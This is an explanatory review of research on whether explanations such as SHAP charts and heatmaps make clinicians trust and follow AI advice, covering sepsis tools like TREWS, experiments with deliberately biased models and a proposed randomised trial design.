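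Some of Khumalo and Alaqra's interviewees worked in breast screening, and they received AI more warmly than the US breast radiologists did. With AI, some of their scans needed one doctor instead of two. One interviewee said that, in an evaluation, screening with their tool found 29% more cancers than two radiologists did without it. For the US radiologists, AI added a step to every case, and they had dealt with false positives for years. Both groups could check the images, and Khumalo and Alaqra's interviewees acknowledged that most AI tools in clinical use are opaque. Better accuracy and a lighter workload are therefore more likely than transparency to explain the warmer reception, although the two studies covered different hospitals and years, and a few interviews are weak evidence of how a whole department behaves.

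### Explanations and familiarity

Explanations may matter more when a tool is new. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. These clinicians valued explanations most for complicated patients and inexperienced staff. Eleven of the 14 said their trust would depend on using a tool repeatedly and seeing whether it was right. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help establish trust at first but matter less as clinicians get to know the tool.

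A Canadian study in Liu and colleagues' review supports the same conclusion. Intensive care and emergency clinicians said that published accuracy measures mattered when they first started using a tool, but that they would keep using it only if it was repeatedly right about their own patients.

If this is correct, missing explanations are more likely to keep clinicians from adopting a tool than to make regular users abandon it. But Rahman and colleagues interviewed each person only once, for up to an hour, so they did not see anyone's need for explanations fade. None of the decision-support tools that these clinicians had used at work were driven by AI, so they were predicting how they would feel about an AI tool after long use. If a tool gives many false alarms, clinicians might also never develop the trust that is supposed to replace explanations.

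Rahman and colleagues also tested how much the content of an explanation mattered. They showed the clinicians two patients whose deterioration a prototype had correctly predicted, along with explanations produced by two methods. For one patient, the main factor in one explanation was the vital sign that had set off the alarm, while the other explanation didn't mention that sign. Such discrepancies didn't trouble most of the clinicians. Six said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations, and several said an alert would prompt them to examine the patient in any case.

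This suggests that the exact reasons matter less to clinicians than the opacity account implies, at least for an alert meant mainly to send someone to the bedside. But both predictions were correct, and clinicians probably need an explanation most when a prediction is wrong.

Twelve of the 14 also said they trusted a tool more when it agreed with their own thinking. An explanation that wins a clinician's trust by confirming what she already believes will seldom change what she does. A tool is most useful when it is right and she is wrong, and its reasons are then least likely to match hers.

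### The limits of stated reasons

Surveys suggest that clinicians set aside AI results they disagree with. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* (Hwang, Hejazian and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 questionnaire studies of doctors and trainees. In 18 of these, between 64% and 86% of respondents said that doctors who disagreed with an AI recommendation would rely on their own judgement or consult a senior colleague. This fits the opacity account, since a colleague can give reasons. But respondents might have said the same about a tool that explained every result, because doctors are used to making the final decision themselves.

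Only 14 of the 115 studies covered a specific use of AI. The other 101 covered AI in health care generally, so each respondent had to imagine a tool. Someone who imagines a mysterious machine that issues diagnoses will probably want explanations, but people with a real tool in front of them may answer differently. Hwang and colleagues cite one study in which clinicians evaluating an AI sepsis alert were curious about how it worked but said that understanding its logic in an individual case would not change their decisions. The doctors and nurses in Chicago who complained of unclear alerts were also talking about a tool they used, which makes their complaint more credible than a general wish for transparency.

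Interviewers can also prompt the answers they are looking for. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany a prototype that estimates from seven blood values whether a patient's heart failure is about to get worse. All of them saw the same prediction with three kinds of explanation:

- **Feature attribution** assigns each input a share of the prediction. The prototype used SHAP, the commonest method, and displayed the shares as coloured bars.
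- **A counterfactual explanation** lists small changes to the blood values that would have led to a different prediction.
- **An anchor** is a rule that states which conditions were enough to produce the prediction.

Twelve of the 15 ranked SHAP first, and 14 said it helped them understand the prediction. Seven were confused at some point about what its values meant, but a brief explanation usually cleared this up.

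These results are useful to a designer who has already decided to include an explanation. They don't show that clinicians would reject the tool without one, because no participant saw the prediction without an explanation. The interviewers focused on the explanations, asking how far each one improved understanding, helped with decisions and supported trust. One of the two interviewers had helped to develop the prototype, which may have made participants more polite about it. Eight participants had never used AI at work. The skin patch that would supply the blood values was still at an early stage of development, so participants were judging a tool that didn't yet exist, and they had no patients waiting while they did so.

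Clinicians may also like an explanation without using it well. Nine of the 15 thought SHAP gave them some information about how accurate or reliable the prediction was, but it only shows which blood values moved the score and by how much. A clinician can use that to spot an implausible reason, but a wrong prediction may have reasons that look sensible. Ten of the 15 said the SHAP explanation agreed with their own assessment of the patient, so this case could not show what they would do if it contradicted them.

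Small samples make it hard to tell how common any reason is. If one clinician in ten had given up on a tool because of its opacity, a random sample of 14 clinicians would still include none of them 23% of the time. If 7 of the 14 say they need explanations, the true share could plausibly be from about 23% to 77%. The samples also aren't random. Haas and colleagues recruited through professional networks, and all 115 questionnaire studies in Hwang and colleagues' review used convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to reach. People who volunteer to talk about AI may have unusually strong opinions about it.

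Even a clinician who knows why she dismissed an AI result may give only part of the reason. If she was in a hurry and also couldn't see why the tool gave that result, she may mention only the missing explanation because it sounds more professional. The breast radiologists complained about unexplained marks, false positives and lack of time, but we can't tell which of these mattered most. The same is true of the Chicago clinicians' complaints.

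Even a clinician who sincerely wants an explanation won't necessarily use a tool more once she has it. The bone-age radiologists badly wanted to know which bones their tool relied on. One said that if the tool relied on the wrist, "we would maybe disagree with it", because she and her colleagues gave more weight to the fingers. An explanation might have given her a better reason to dismiss the result.

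The hospital could have tested whether opacity made radiologists dismiss the bone-age tool's results. Lebovitz and colleagues learned from published research that the tool's algorithm could map the parts of the X-ray that contributed most to each result, but the hospital had not installed this feature. It could have given the maps to half of the radiologists and compared how often each group changed its diagnosis.

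## Do clinicians follow AI advice more when it comes with an explanation?

Researchers have compared AI advice with and without explanations for several tools, nearly always using written patient cases, but nobody seems to have done so for the bone-age tool. Clinicians often rated advice more highly when it was explained, but in several experiments they followed it about as often without an explanation. In one experiment, however, explanations made advice much more persuasive. When the advice was wrong, explanations seldom helped clinicians notice.

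### How feature attribution works

In several of the experiments, the AI's output was explained with feature attribution, often shown as a SHAP chart. Suppose a simple sepsis score adds 0.05 points for each heartbeat per minute, 1 point for each unit of lactate in the blood and 2 points if a doctor has ordered antibiotics. The average patient on the ward has a heart rate of 80 and a lactate of 1, and one patient in ten has an antibiotic order, so the average score is 5.2. A new patient has a heart rate of 120, a lactate of 3 and an antibiotic order, so she scores 11. Feature attribution divides the 5.8-point difference between her score and the average among the three inputs.

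| Input | Her points | Average points | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 6.0 | 4.0 | +2.0 |
| Lactate | 3.0 | 1.0 | +2.0 |
| Antibiotic order | 2.0 | 0.2 | +1.8 |
| Total | 11.0 | 5.2 | +5.8 |

In an additive score like this one, an input's attribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average. Many models aren't additive. Suppose one adds 6 points only when heart rate and lactate are both high, and we start from a patient with neither. If we raise the heart rate first, it adds nothing and the lactate adds 6, but if we raise the lactate first, the heart rate adds all 6. SHAP averages over every possible order, so it gives each input 3 points.

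These numbers don't measure causal effects. The antibiotic order raised the patient's score because doctors tend to order antibiotics when they suspect an infection. If the doctor cancelled the order, the score would fall to 9, but the patient would be no safer. *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, which used SHAP on a small group of patients, cautions that the resulting rankings describe the model and are not firm evidence about biology.

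The numbers also don't show whether the prediction is right, since they add up to 5.8 whether or not the patient has sepsis. A nurse could catch a mistake only by using her own knowledge, for example that the lactate sample was faulty.

### Weight of advice

Researchers can measure advice-taking with a quantity called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

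Suppose a doctor plans to give a patient 500 ml of fluid, the tool recommends 1,000 ml, and she settles on 750 ml. She has moved halfway towards the recommendation, so the advice has a weight of 0.5. The weight would be 0 if she had kept her original dose and 1 if she had adopted the tool's. A doctor who adopts a dangerous recommendation also scores 1, so a high weight is desirable only when the advice is sound.

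*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (2025) used this measure and found the largest effect of explanations on decisions. Sixty-three surgeons and physicians decided what blood products to prescribe before operations, then saw the tool's advice and answered again. The average weight of advice was 0.50 with the advice alone, 0.61 with a SHAP chart added, and 0.73 with both the chart and a written clinical explanation. If a doctor planned to order two units of blood and the tool advised six, these averages would correspond to final orders of 4.0, 4.4 and 4.9 units.

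This is good evidence for the opacity account, at least within a single session. The SHAP chart and the written explanation each produced about half of the increase. However, a written explanation can contain the kind of medical reasoning a colleague might offer, so the doctors may have been responding more to a good clinical argument than to a better understanding of how the model worked.

### Two experiments on sepsis treatment

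In two other experiments, explanations had almost no effect on clinicians' decisions. Both used versions of the AI Clinician, a model that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. The model sorts patients into 750 groups with similar vital signs and test results and, for each group, recommends the treatment it estimates would save the most lives.

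Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, asked 24 intensive care clinicians to think aloud while they treated four patients on a screen. Each clinician treated the first patient without AI, saw a text recommendation for the second, and saw a recommendation with a SHAP chart for the third. For the fourth, they saw a chart that ranked five possible treatments and showed how often clinicians had used each. They had to decide whether to start or increase fluids and vasopressors, stop or reduce them, or leave them unchanged. Sivaraman and colleagues chose patients for whom the AI disagreed with what most clinicians had done.

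The clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the SHAP chart than with text alone, and said it gave them more confidence. But they chose the same treatment as the AI about 42% of the time with either version, compared with 33% when they had not seen its recommendation. That is about ten of 24 decisions with each version, and eight of 24 without the recommendation. With so few decisions, the study could easily have missed an effect of 20 percentage points. Everyone also saw the versions in the same order, so we can't separate the effect of the SHAP chart from the effect of getting used to the AI.

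Agreement rates also left out much of what the clinicians did. Seven of them never let the AI influence a decision, two took some part of its advice every time, and three either accepted a recommendation completely or rejected it. The other 12 picked out parts they liked, which Sivaraman and colleagues call "negotiation". One accepted the plan to give a vasopressor but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours. The explanation might have affected which parts clinicians accepted without changing how often their decisions matched the whole recommendation.

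The SHAP chart explained the treatment poorly because it showed which measurements had placed the patient in her group, but not why fluids or vasopressors would suit that group. One clinician couldn't see why a low blood urea level should lead to fluids and not vasopressors, and didn't follow the AI's recommendation. Another was surprised that the chart featured urea and left out the pressure in the central veins, and spent "a little bit more mental energy" guessing where the recommendation had come from. The clinicians rated cases as harder when they had more explanatory material to consider, although with the SHAP chart this difference could have been due to chance.

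A better chart would not have resolved all their objections. Eleven clinicians said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see how her circulation responded, and they considered these checks more reliable than any information the AI had. Some thought its fluid doses were absurdly small, and eight expected it to follow the standard guidelines.

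In a larger experiment without the fixed order, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*) recruited 86 intensive care doctors. After four practice cases, each doctor prescribed fluid and vasopressor doses for 12 patients. For each patient, the doctor saw either the patient's data alone or the data with one of three additions: a chart of what other doctors had prescribed for similar patients, the AI's recommended doses, or those doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient in different conditions, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions.

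| Added information | Change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | Change in vasopressor dose (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's recommendation clearly changed what doctors prescribed, but adding an explanation did not increase its influence. These figures measure the distance, in either direction, from the doses doctors chose without help, so they are not weights of advice. Doctors spent about as long on each case with the explanation (83 seconds) as without it (79 seconds), so they can't have studied it for long.

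The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient was most typical of her group. This would be little help to a doctor who wants to know what is unusual about a patient, and some participants complained that the listed measurements made no physiological sense. Participants rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness on average. The result is therefore strong evidence that poor explanations don't make clinicians more likely to follow advice, but much weaker evidence about good ones.

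Nagendran and colleagues also found that doctors who called the explanations useful were no more likely to follow explained advice. This is a good reason to be cautious about the interviews in which clinicians ask for explanations.

The form of the explanation probably accounts for part of the difference between these experiments and the one on blood products. A written clinical argument is easier to use than a list of measurements. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) found that members of the public and medical students responded more to an explanation's format than to its content, and often preferred text. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate and more receptive when the AI pointed to features of the image in front of them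 than when it gave a general explanation based on typical examples. The radiologists were largely unaware that the type of explanation influenced them.

The studies also differ in design. The blood experiment measured how far each doctor moved from her own first answer, which removes most of the ordinary variation among doctors. Nagendran and colleagues compared different doctors' doses for the same patient. Those doses vary widely even without AI, so a small effect would have been harder to detect.

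### What happens when the advice is wrong

An explanation that makes clinicians follow all advice more often will also make them follow bad advice more often. Regulators and developers hope that clinicians who see faulty reasons will instead reject the result. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' breathing to fail. They diagnosed two patients without AI and six with it, and for three of those six, the researchers had deliberately biased the model. About half also saw explanations.

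The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of a chest X-ray that most influenced the model. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith report that this model's heatmaps highlighted signs such as low bone density, which indicates age but not pneumonia. A clinician who understood this had good reason to reject the model's prediction.

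| | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time. The biased models reduced their accuracy far more than the standard model improved it. Adding heatmaps to the biased models appeared to raise accuracy by only 2.3 points, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 2.7-point drop to a 7.2-point gain. The study shows that heatmaps aren't a dependable safeguard, but it doesn't prove they are useless, because a gain of 7 points would undo more than half of the damage.

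Other experiments had similar results. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, clinicians chose antidepressants after seeing good or deliberately poor recommendations with various forms of explanation. Nagendran and colleagues note that the explanations did not stop the poor recommendations from misleading them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the scan that most influenced its output. The last increase was small enough to be due to chance.

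More recent work with written explanations has found the same difficulty. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared AI advice with and without explanations in everyday language. Explanations raised appropriate reliance (accepting correct advice or overriding incorrect advice) by 2.1 points with one type of advice and 3.8 points with another. But participants overrode incorrect advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, so there was no sign that explanations helped them spot mistakes.

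Chatbots can also cite sources, which clinicians often say they want. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions before and after seeing a language model's advice. When a physician was wrong and the model was right, the physician adopted the model's answer 34% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation and 77% if it had one. When the physician was right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation but only 35% if it had one.

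Whether citations helped therefore depends on how often the model was right when it and the physician disagreed. If that share is *p* and one of them was always right, physicians would end up with the right answer in 0.34*p* + 0.92(1 − *p*) of disagreements without citations and 0.77*p* + 0.35(1 − *p*) with them. Citations would improve decisions if *p* was above 0.57 and worsen them if it was below. This assumes that the citations caused the difference, but the researchers compared one set of questions answered with supporting citations to another set answered without them, and the two sets may have differed in other ways.

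Some experiments can't detect this problem. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. If all the advice is correct, anything that makes people follow it more often also makes them more accurate.

### When lower acceptance is better

A good explanation can also lower acceptance while improving decisions. Suppose 80 of a tool's 100 recommendations are right. Without explanations, clinicians can't tell the right ones from the wrong ones and accept 70% of each, or 56 right and 14 wrong. With explanations, they accept 80% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, or 64 right and 4 wrong. Total acceptance falls from 70 to 68, but clinicians make 18 more correct decisions because they accept 8 more right recommendations and reject 10 more wrong ones.

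A hospital that tracked only uptake would conclude that the explanations had failed. Researchers would conclude the same if they measured how much weight clinicians gave the advice but didn't record whether it was right. The more often the tool was wrong, the more a useful explanation would lower acceptance.

Advice can also improve clinicians' decisions even when they don't accept it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), 228 US critical care physicians each treated up to six patients with unusually difficult sepsis. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to receive one of three forms of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment beforehand.

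| Advice | Physicians chose a best-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The recommendations were poor for these patients, but physicians who saw a single recommendation did much better than they would have by following it. They often chose a similar treatment, for example by accepting the recommended fluids but adjusting the vasopressors. A count of accepted recommendations would record those choices as rejections. A few physicians wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the patient.

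None of the three groups did significantly better than physicians without AI, so it is unclear whether the advice helped. The experiment compared forms of advice, none of which included an explanation, so it can't show what an explanation would have added. Sivaraman and colleagues had expected the less prescriptive forms to leave physicians more room to reason, but some physicians found conflicting options frustrating, and the simplest form led to the best decisions. That result gives designers a reason to keep advice short.

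### Trust is not use

Many studies ask clinicians how much they trust a tool instead of observing what they do. In *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) found ten studies that measured the effect of explanations on trust. Trust rose in five and did not change significantly in three. In the other two, clear and relevant explanations raised trust, while complicated or contradictory ones could lower it. One of the ten had two participants, and another didn't report how many it had. Rosenbacke and colleagues rated the risk of bias as at least moderate in all ten.

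The reviewed studies also suggest why clinicians might like explanations but not use them. Physicians and pharmacists in one study skipped explanations that delayed a decision, seemed redundant or didn't interest them. Others misread the explanations or looked at them only to confirm what they already thought. In a later study by the same team, clinicians were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations.

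Agreement may affect trust more than explanation does. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, clinicians' trust scores rose by an average of 17.5% when the AI explained its diagnoses in terms dermatologists use. But their average score was more than 50% higher when they agreed with the AI's diagnosis (7.55) than when they disagreed (4.8). They also trusted low-confidence diagnoses as much as high-confidence ones, even though the explanation included the AI's level of confidence. An explanation that raises trust equally for both does not help clinicians decide which diagnoses to believe.

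Explanations don't always raise trust either. Those tested in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* had no significant effect on health professionals' trust, satisfaction or understanding, and most of the professionals were already positive about the recommendation alone. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tracked participants' gaze as they used a prototype for planning nurses' shifts. Participants welcomed the explanations and looked at them, but did not accept more of the advice. The researchers suspect that simply seeing a reason reassured participants, who did not check whether it was a good one.

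The effect of explanations may also depend on experience. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe an experiment in which doctors without specialist training in radiology read X-rays more accurately when the AI marked what it had found, whereas radiologists did not improve significantly. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) cites a study of skin diagnosis in which explanations led lay people to defer to the AI too readily, while experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice. Explanations might therefore increase use most among junior staff, who may also be less able to tell when the AI is wrong.

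### The value of explanations apart from uptake

Explanations may be worth providing even if they don't make clinicians follow a tool more. *Critical Engagement* (2025), a philosophical paper from Oxford, argues that a clinician who can see why a model recommends something can compare its reasons with her own and decide whether to change her mind, and that she may become better at her job by doing so. On this view, an explanation can succeed even when she rejects the advice, provided she learns something from the disagreement.

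Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) are sceptical of current methods for explaining AI results. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, they argue that a heatmap shows which part of an image influenced a model's result, but not what the model detected there. If the colour covers part of a lung, a doctor may assume that the model responded to the same shadow she noticed, when it may have responded to something irrelevant. This can give her false confidence in a result that happens to match her own view. The three researchers recommend that hospitals rely on thorough testing of a model's performance, and they see explanations as more useful to developers looking for faults than to clinicians treating one patient.

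The two sides disagree mainly about whether an explanation accurately represents what the model did, and whether a busy clinician can interpret it. The Michigan heatmaps support the sceptics on the second point, because they highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray and clinicians still followed the biased models. A developer who looked at a few hundred of the heatmaps together might well have noticed that they kept highlighting bones.

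The argument from *Critical Engagement* is harder to test because clinicians would need time to learn from a tool's reasons. If nurses gradually discovered that a sepsis model gave too much weight to fast heart rates, they might make better use of its alerts after six months, but an hour-long experiment would miss that benefit. It would also miss the effect if long use taught them to skip the explanations.

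### From written cases to live alerts

In nearly all of these experiments, clinicians had agreed to take part in a single session and had little else to do during it. The physicians in the 2026 sepsis experiment spent a median of 106 seconds on each decision. Real alerts get much less attention. In *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care*, a trial that used pop-ups to recruit patients with heart failure, doctors who received one of the trial's alerts also received a median of 28 unrelated alerts that day. A written case also ensures that the clinician sees the explanation.

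Repeated use might make explanations either more or less effective. A clinician who sees a SHAP chart every day will learn to read it faster, but she may also stop looking at it if the same three inputs come up every time.

Shia, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a tool with SHAP explanations in live use, although it schedules nurses' shifts and doesn't advise on patients. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, they followed 156 nurses at a hospital in Taiwan for six months after the tool was introduced. By the third month, 148 had adopted it but only 82 regularly looked at the explanations, so at least 66 used the tool without regularly checking its reasons. Nurses who looked at the explanations more were also more satisfied, perhaps because the explanations pleased them or because satisfied nurses were more curious. All the nurses had access to the explanations, so we can't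 tell how many would have adopted the tool without them.

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned clinicians to receive the same live AI alert with or without an explanation. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* tested a pop-up about kidney injury that displayed the patient's creatinine (a blood marker of kidney function), its recent trend and the drugs that might be responsible. Clinicians in the comparison group received no alert, so any effect could have come from the warning, the explanation or both.

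A recent Korean trial has the same limitation. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how four hospitals switched, in random order, from their usual warning scores to an AI tool that predicts cardiac arrest. The results, due in 2027, should show whether the tool as a whole helps patients, but not whether clinicians would use it more if it explained its scores.

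### A two-by-two trial

A hospital could separate the effects of missing explanations and poor workflow fit by randomly assigning clinicians to four versions of one alert: the existing one, one with an explanation, one with redesigned delivery, and one with both changes. The redesigned alert might appear only after the nurse has finished entering data, or she might be able to reopen it after closing it. All four versions would use the same model and threshold.

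With this design, the hospital would compare everyone who had explanations with everyone who did not, and everyone who had the new delivery with everyone who did not, so each clinician would contribute to both comparisons. It could also check whether explanations worked better with the new delivery, as we would expect if nurses currently ignore explanations because they lack time.

Hospitals already have the technical means to compare different versions of an alert. *Rationale and design of the Novel Uses of adaptive Designs* describes a randomised trial of many versions of a medication alert. Some appear when a doctor opens the patient's record and others when she enters an order. The trial also includes a simplified version, one that words the risk differently, and one with a follow-up message.

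To estimate the size of the trial, suppose clinicians respond to 13% of alerts, the figure reported from Yale, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 18%. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with a 5% risk of a false positive, the number of alerts in each arm of the comparison is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.13 × 0.87 + 0.18 × 0.82) / (0.18 − 0.13)² ≈ 820.

The number of alerts needed to test whether explanations increase acceptance depends on the starting rate. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* tested alerts about diagnoses missing from patients' records, and clinicians accepted 22.1% of the suggestions. A trial would need about 1,160 alerts per arm to detect a rise from 22% to 27%.

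Both calculations treat every alert as independent. But some nurses answer most alerts and others answer almost none, so 20 alerts to one nurse carry less information than one alert to each of 20 nurses. The intraclass correlation measures how similar one person's responses are to each other. If it is 0.1 and each clinician gets 20 alerts, the hospital needs 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many alerts. That is about 2,400 alerts from 120 clinicians in each arm, or 240 clinicians in total, with 60 on each version.

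Collecting more alerts from each clinician would help only a little, because the hospital would still need at least 82 clinicians per arm. It would need roughly 960 clinicians, about four times as many as for the main comparison, to test whether explanations worked better with the new delivery and detect a difference of five points between the two effects. If the new delivery sent alerts to a different member of the team, the hospital would probably have to randomise whole wards, which usually takes more alerts still.

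The hospital should also record which alerts were correct, because an explanation that helps nurses dismiss false alarms could lower the overall response rate. If 12% of alerts are correct, each arm would need more than 6,800 alerts to include 820 correct ones, and more still to account for clinicians who get several alerts.

A large hospital group could collect that many alerts quickly. Yale reportedly had about 460 a day, so it could reach the 4,800 needed for the main comparison in under two weeks. A result that early would show how nurses react to a new kind of alert. To find out whether explanations keep nurses from abandoning the alerts, the hospital group would have to keep all four versions running and measure responses again after six months and a year.

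## Why did some sepsis tools keep their users?

Nobody has run that trial, but some evidence comes from hospitals where staff kept responding to a sepsis tool. The best-known examples are TREWS at Johns Hopkins, Sepsis Watch at Duke and eCART at Yale. TREWS shows clinicians some of the reasons for an alert and Sepsis Watch shows none, so comparing the two is a rough test of whether clinicians need explanations to keep using a tool.

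### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, lab results, notes and medical history. Its developers left antibiotics out of the data, so a doctor who orders them doesn't raise the score, as she could with the first Epic model. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, describe what happens when the system flags a patient:

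1. An icon appears in the clinician's patient list. Nothing pops up, and she can carry on with what she was doing.
2. A nurse can check the patient first and pass the alert on if there are signs of infection or confusion.
3. A doctor, nurse practitioner or physician assistant clicks the icon. A page opens with the patient's data, the estimated chances of sepsis and death, and the treatments already under way.
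4. She records whether she thinks the patient has sepsis. The system asks for this answer but doesn't insist on it.
5. If she confirms sepsis, she can order treatment from the same page.

The page also partly explains the risk estimate by listing the measurements the model used, with a star beside the most important ones. To choose them, the software replaces each measurement in turn with the average for all patients, recalculates the risk, and stars the measurements that change it most. For an additive score, this gives the same values as SHAP. But if two measurements raise the risk only in combination, the method attributes the whole increase to each, whereas SHAP would split it between them. Clinicians see only the stars, so they can't tell how much each measurement mattered.

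Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS flagged 31,591 of 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals. Clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of those flagged, compared with the 6% to 45% that Henry and colleagues cite for earlier decision-support systems. The 89% includes evaluations entered at any time. Sepsis can kill within hours, so it matters more that clinicians answered 73% of alerts within three hours and 53% within one.

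The 89% is also an average over the whole study, so the response rate could have fallen during it. The decline can't have been very steep, though. If the alerts were spread evenly and clinicians answered every one in the first half, they must have answered almost 80% in the second.

TREWS flagged 82% of sepsis cases, and 25% of the patients it flagged had sepsis by the researchers' criteria. Clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, but only about half of the patients they confirmed met those criteria. Some of the others may have had an infection that early treatment kept from getting worse, but the alert may also have led clinicians to treat patients who didn't need it. Henry and colleagues could not measure overtreatment.

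Albert Wu, who worked on the study, told the American Medical Association in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that most earlier systems were wrong much more often than right, which undermined confidence. TREWS was also wrong more often than right by either measure, so a sepsis alert apparently doesn't have to be right most of the time to keep its users.

Rare alerts may help a tool keep its users. TREWS flagged about 13 patients a day at each hospital. The 1,965 clinicians who used it entered an average of 14 evaluations each over the study, which lasted 11 months to two years depending on the hospital. At that rate, even clinicians who found the alerts annoying would have had little reason to make a habit of ignoring them.

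### Which alerts clinicians answered

Henry and colleagues studied which clinicians responded to TREWS alerts within three hours when a patient with sepsis had no antibiotic order yet. Emergency department clinicians were 22% more likely to respond than ward clinicians. Clinicians who had recently answered another TREWS alert were also 22% more likely to respond, either because practice made it easier or because some people answer alerts more readily. Clinicians were less likely to respond when their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which fits the view that alert fatigue comes from overload.

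The patient's age made a clear difference to whether clinicians answered an alert, but the patient's condition did not. Clinicians dismissed 712 (29%) of the 2,463 correct alerts that they answered promptly. They were more likely to dismiss a correct alert if the patient lacked the typical symptoms of sepsis, was younger or was severely ill in other ways. They also dismissed more correct alerts in the evening and at night.

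These dismissals are some of the best evidence in the TREWS data for the opacity account, because a convincing reason might have changed the doctor's mind. But doctors dismissed the alerts even though the starred measurements were on the page. Either the stars were a poor explanation, or the doctors didn't look at them, or they looked and were unconvinced.

### What TREWS users understood

In *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used TREWS for at least six months at one of the hospitals. None fully understood the model. Some thought it checked whether measurements had crossed fixed thresholds, as the hospital's previous alert had done, when it had actually learned from past patients how combinations of measurements relate to risk.

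Not understanding TREWS's logic in a particular case didn't put clinicians off, and they didn't expect that understanding it would change their decisions. One physician said it was "more than enough" to know that TREWS was a machine-learning tool that did data mining. Clinicians also had little time to look at the information about which measurements mattered most. They had come to trust the tool by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it and learning how the developers had tested it.

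Clinicians could also check the alerts themselves. At their request, the developers made TREWS wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before it alerted anyone. This delayed the alerts, but a doctor who went to the bedside could usually find something wrong. When interviewers asked what would persuade them to act before symptoms appeared, clinicians suggested trial evidence, or seeing patients develop sepsis after someone had dismissed the alert.

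These interviews don't show that clinicians would accept TREWS without any reasons, because all 20 interviewees could see the patient's data and the stars. They may have meant that they didn't need to follow the model's calculations, but they could still have wanted to know that the patient's blood pressure had dropped. The sample also left out anyone who had stopped using the tool early.

### Did TREWS save lives?

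A separate study, led by Roy Adams, compared sepsis patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours with those whose alerts nobody evaluated in that time. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* reports that deaths were 18.7% lower in the first group. Medical Xpress (2022) reports a larger benefit for patients the tool also flagged as high risk, with a death rate 4.5 percentage points lower after adjustment.

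Nobody randomly assigned patients in this study to a timely or a late response, although Mirugwe calls it a trial. All the patients were in hospitals that used TREWS, and those who got a late response may have differed in other ways. Freethink points out that their care teams may have been smaller or overwhelmed.

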